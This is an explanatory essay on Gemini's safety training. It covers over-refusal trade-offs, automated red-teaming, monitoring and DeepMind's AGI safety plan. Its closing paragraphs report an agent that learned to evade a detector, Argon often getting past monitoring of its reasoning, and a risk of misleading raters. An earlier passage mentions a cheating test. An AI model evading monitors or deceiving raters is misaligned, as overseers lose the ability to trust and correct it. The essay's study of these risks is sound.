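Google has published too little to compare the designs in detail. It has not disclosed how many human comparisons it used, what the critics' rubrics contain or how it combines their grades with the reward model's scores. The method of combining them matters because Sparrow's formula could favour a popular reply that probably broke a rule, and nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini's training has the same weakness. The original report, as reproduced by HackerNoon, says that the workers who prepared data earned at least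 a local living wage, but that doesn't show whose preferences the model learned. Stanford CRFM marked Google's methods of acquiring data as "not disclosed" in its December 2025 *Google Transparency Report*.

### Learning to refuse less

Gemini's developers faced the same trade-off as Anthropic and the Sparrow team. Gemini 2.0 was safer than Gemini 1.5 but refused many harmless requests, so for Gemini 2.5 they worked on making the model more willing to help. The table gives changes in automated test scores, each relative to the corresponding Gemini 1.5 model:

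| Model | Policy violations in English text | Helpfulness and following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | down 12.7% | down 13.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | down 8.2% | up 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | down 0.9% | up 14.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept about two-thirds of the safety improvement and also became more helpful, so safety and helpfulness don't always conflict. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most helpfulness of the three but was hardly safer than its predecessor on this test. All three models produced more violations when responding to images. Google's researchers reviewed the flagged responses by hand and concluded that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. They were judging their own models, and outsiders can't check that conclusion from the published figures.

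The developers also used one set of Gemini models to try to provoke harmful or unhelpful responses from Gemini, and another set to judge whether the attacks succeeded. The judges' scores serve as the reward for training the attacking models. This can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, far more than Sparrow's human testers could. The attacks drew dangerous content from Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.5 per cent of the time and from Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3 per cent of the time. The rate of unhelpful responses fell from 8.9 to 6.1 per cent.

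These rates are not comparable with Sparrow's 8 per cent, because the attackers, rules and judges are all different. Unlike human testing, the method can also miss harms when the attacker, target and judge all come from one family of models, because they may share the same blind spots. Google also continues to use human testers.

### What human preferences still contribute

Gemini's training still uses human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures. The card also mentions reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, where a program can often check the result. Google's July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data still lists human-preference data (Google, 2026), but the listing doesn't show how much the data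 matters.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that reinforcement learning of any kind may now matter less for safety than one would expect. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and gave them supervised fine-tuning with Gemini's usual mixture of examples, but no reinforcement learning. The team then compared these models with the ones Google had released.

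The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. In another test, a model had to make a program run faster and could cheat instead of improving it. The team also ran the models on 50,000 real user prompts and used other models to check the responses for bad behaviour. The two versions scored very similarly across the tests. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

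If the finding is right, imitation does more for safety than Leike and colleagues expected in 2018. They doubted that imitation could stay competitive, though mainly because of how capable the resulting agents would be. In an update on its approach to responsible AI, Google (2026) credits both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with keeping models in line with its content policies.

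However, the experiment does not show that human preferences are unimportant. Gemini's fine-tuning examples can come from other models, and if those models were trained on human preferences, Gemini would pick up some of the effects of that training by copying their outputs. Reinforcement learning may also have had effects that cancelled out, for instance if training on programming tasks encouraged cheating and the critic discouraged it. Separating these effects would require training several versions of Gemini, each without one kind of reward, as the Sparrow team did with its much smaller model.

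Koray Kavukcuoglu announced Google's newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google opened it to developers, companies and consumers on 13 October, according to his follow-up post. By then he had replaced Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, a change that Pichai and Hassabis explained to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training out of 217. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report and the model card in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that the training methods are standard ones, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Human feedback and critics may well still supply part of the reward, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google has not disclosed how much.

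### The safety agenda after 2018

While RLHF became an ordinary part of building products, Google DeepMind's safety researchers kept studying how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out their plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Rohin Shah had reviewed the 2018 agenda in the Alignment Newsletter, and Shane Legg and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote that agenda, also worked on the new paper.

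Shah and colleagues divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, the last of which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. They concentrate on misuse, in which a user tells the system to do harm that its developer does not want, and misalignment, in which the system itself knowingly does such harm.

Both definitions refer to the developer's intentions, whereas the 2018 agenda was about the user's. If the agent Leike and colleagues proposed served its user perfectly, it would also serve a user who wanted to build a weapon. They deliberately set aside the question of when an agent should disobey. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't set that question aside, but putting the developer's intentions first leaves open who should have a say in them.

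Amplified oversight, the successor to recursive reward modeling, aims to let people judge a system's output as well as if they understood all the reasons the system produced it. AI systems help them do this, for example through debate. The plan therefore still depends on outputs being easier to judge than to produce, at least with help. Experiments on assisted judgement have only partly supported this assumption.

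The explicit assumptions have changed more. The two from 2018 were about whether the method could work: whether a model can learn what people want, and whether judging is easier than doing. Shah and colleagues instead make assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep using broadly the current methods for some time.
- AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability.
- Nobody knows when very capable systems will arrive, but they could plausibly do so by 2030.
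- AI may speed up AI research, and so its own improvement.
- Capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them.

The last assumption plays a role similar to that of the step-by-step argument for recursive reward modeling. If each generation of systems is only somewhat more capable than the one before, researchers can test their methods on current models and use those models to help supervise the next. After a large jump, both the tests and the supervision might be inadequate. Researchers still face a practical difficulty if AI speeds up its own development, because progress could be gradual relative to the resources used but very fast in calendar time.

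Leike and colleagues hoped that the right reward function would also prevent dangerous behaviour. Shah and colleagues want developers to train for good behaviour, but also to limit the damage if that training fails. They propose measures such as monitoring the model and restricting what it can access, much as a company protects itself against an employee who might be disloyal.

Google applied the same division to Argon. Mowshowitz reports that monitors check both the model's written reasoning and its actions, and alert a response team when something looks wrong. Google avoids training Argon directly against these monitors or using their output as a training signal. This is sensible because an agent trained against a detector in DeepMind's 2020 tampering experiments learned to evade it.

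Monitors can be unreliable even when they are kept out of training. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often get past the monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching a level of ability at which, without safeguards, it might evade human oversight. Such a model could mislead the people who rate its answers as well as the monitors, and the misled raters' feedback would reward it for doing so.
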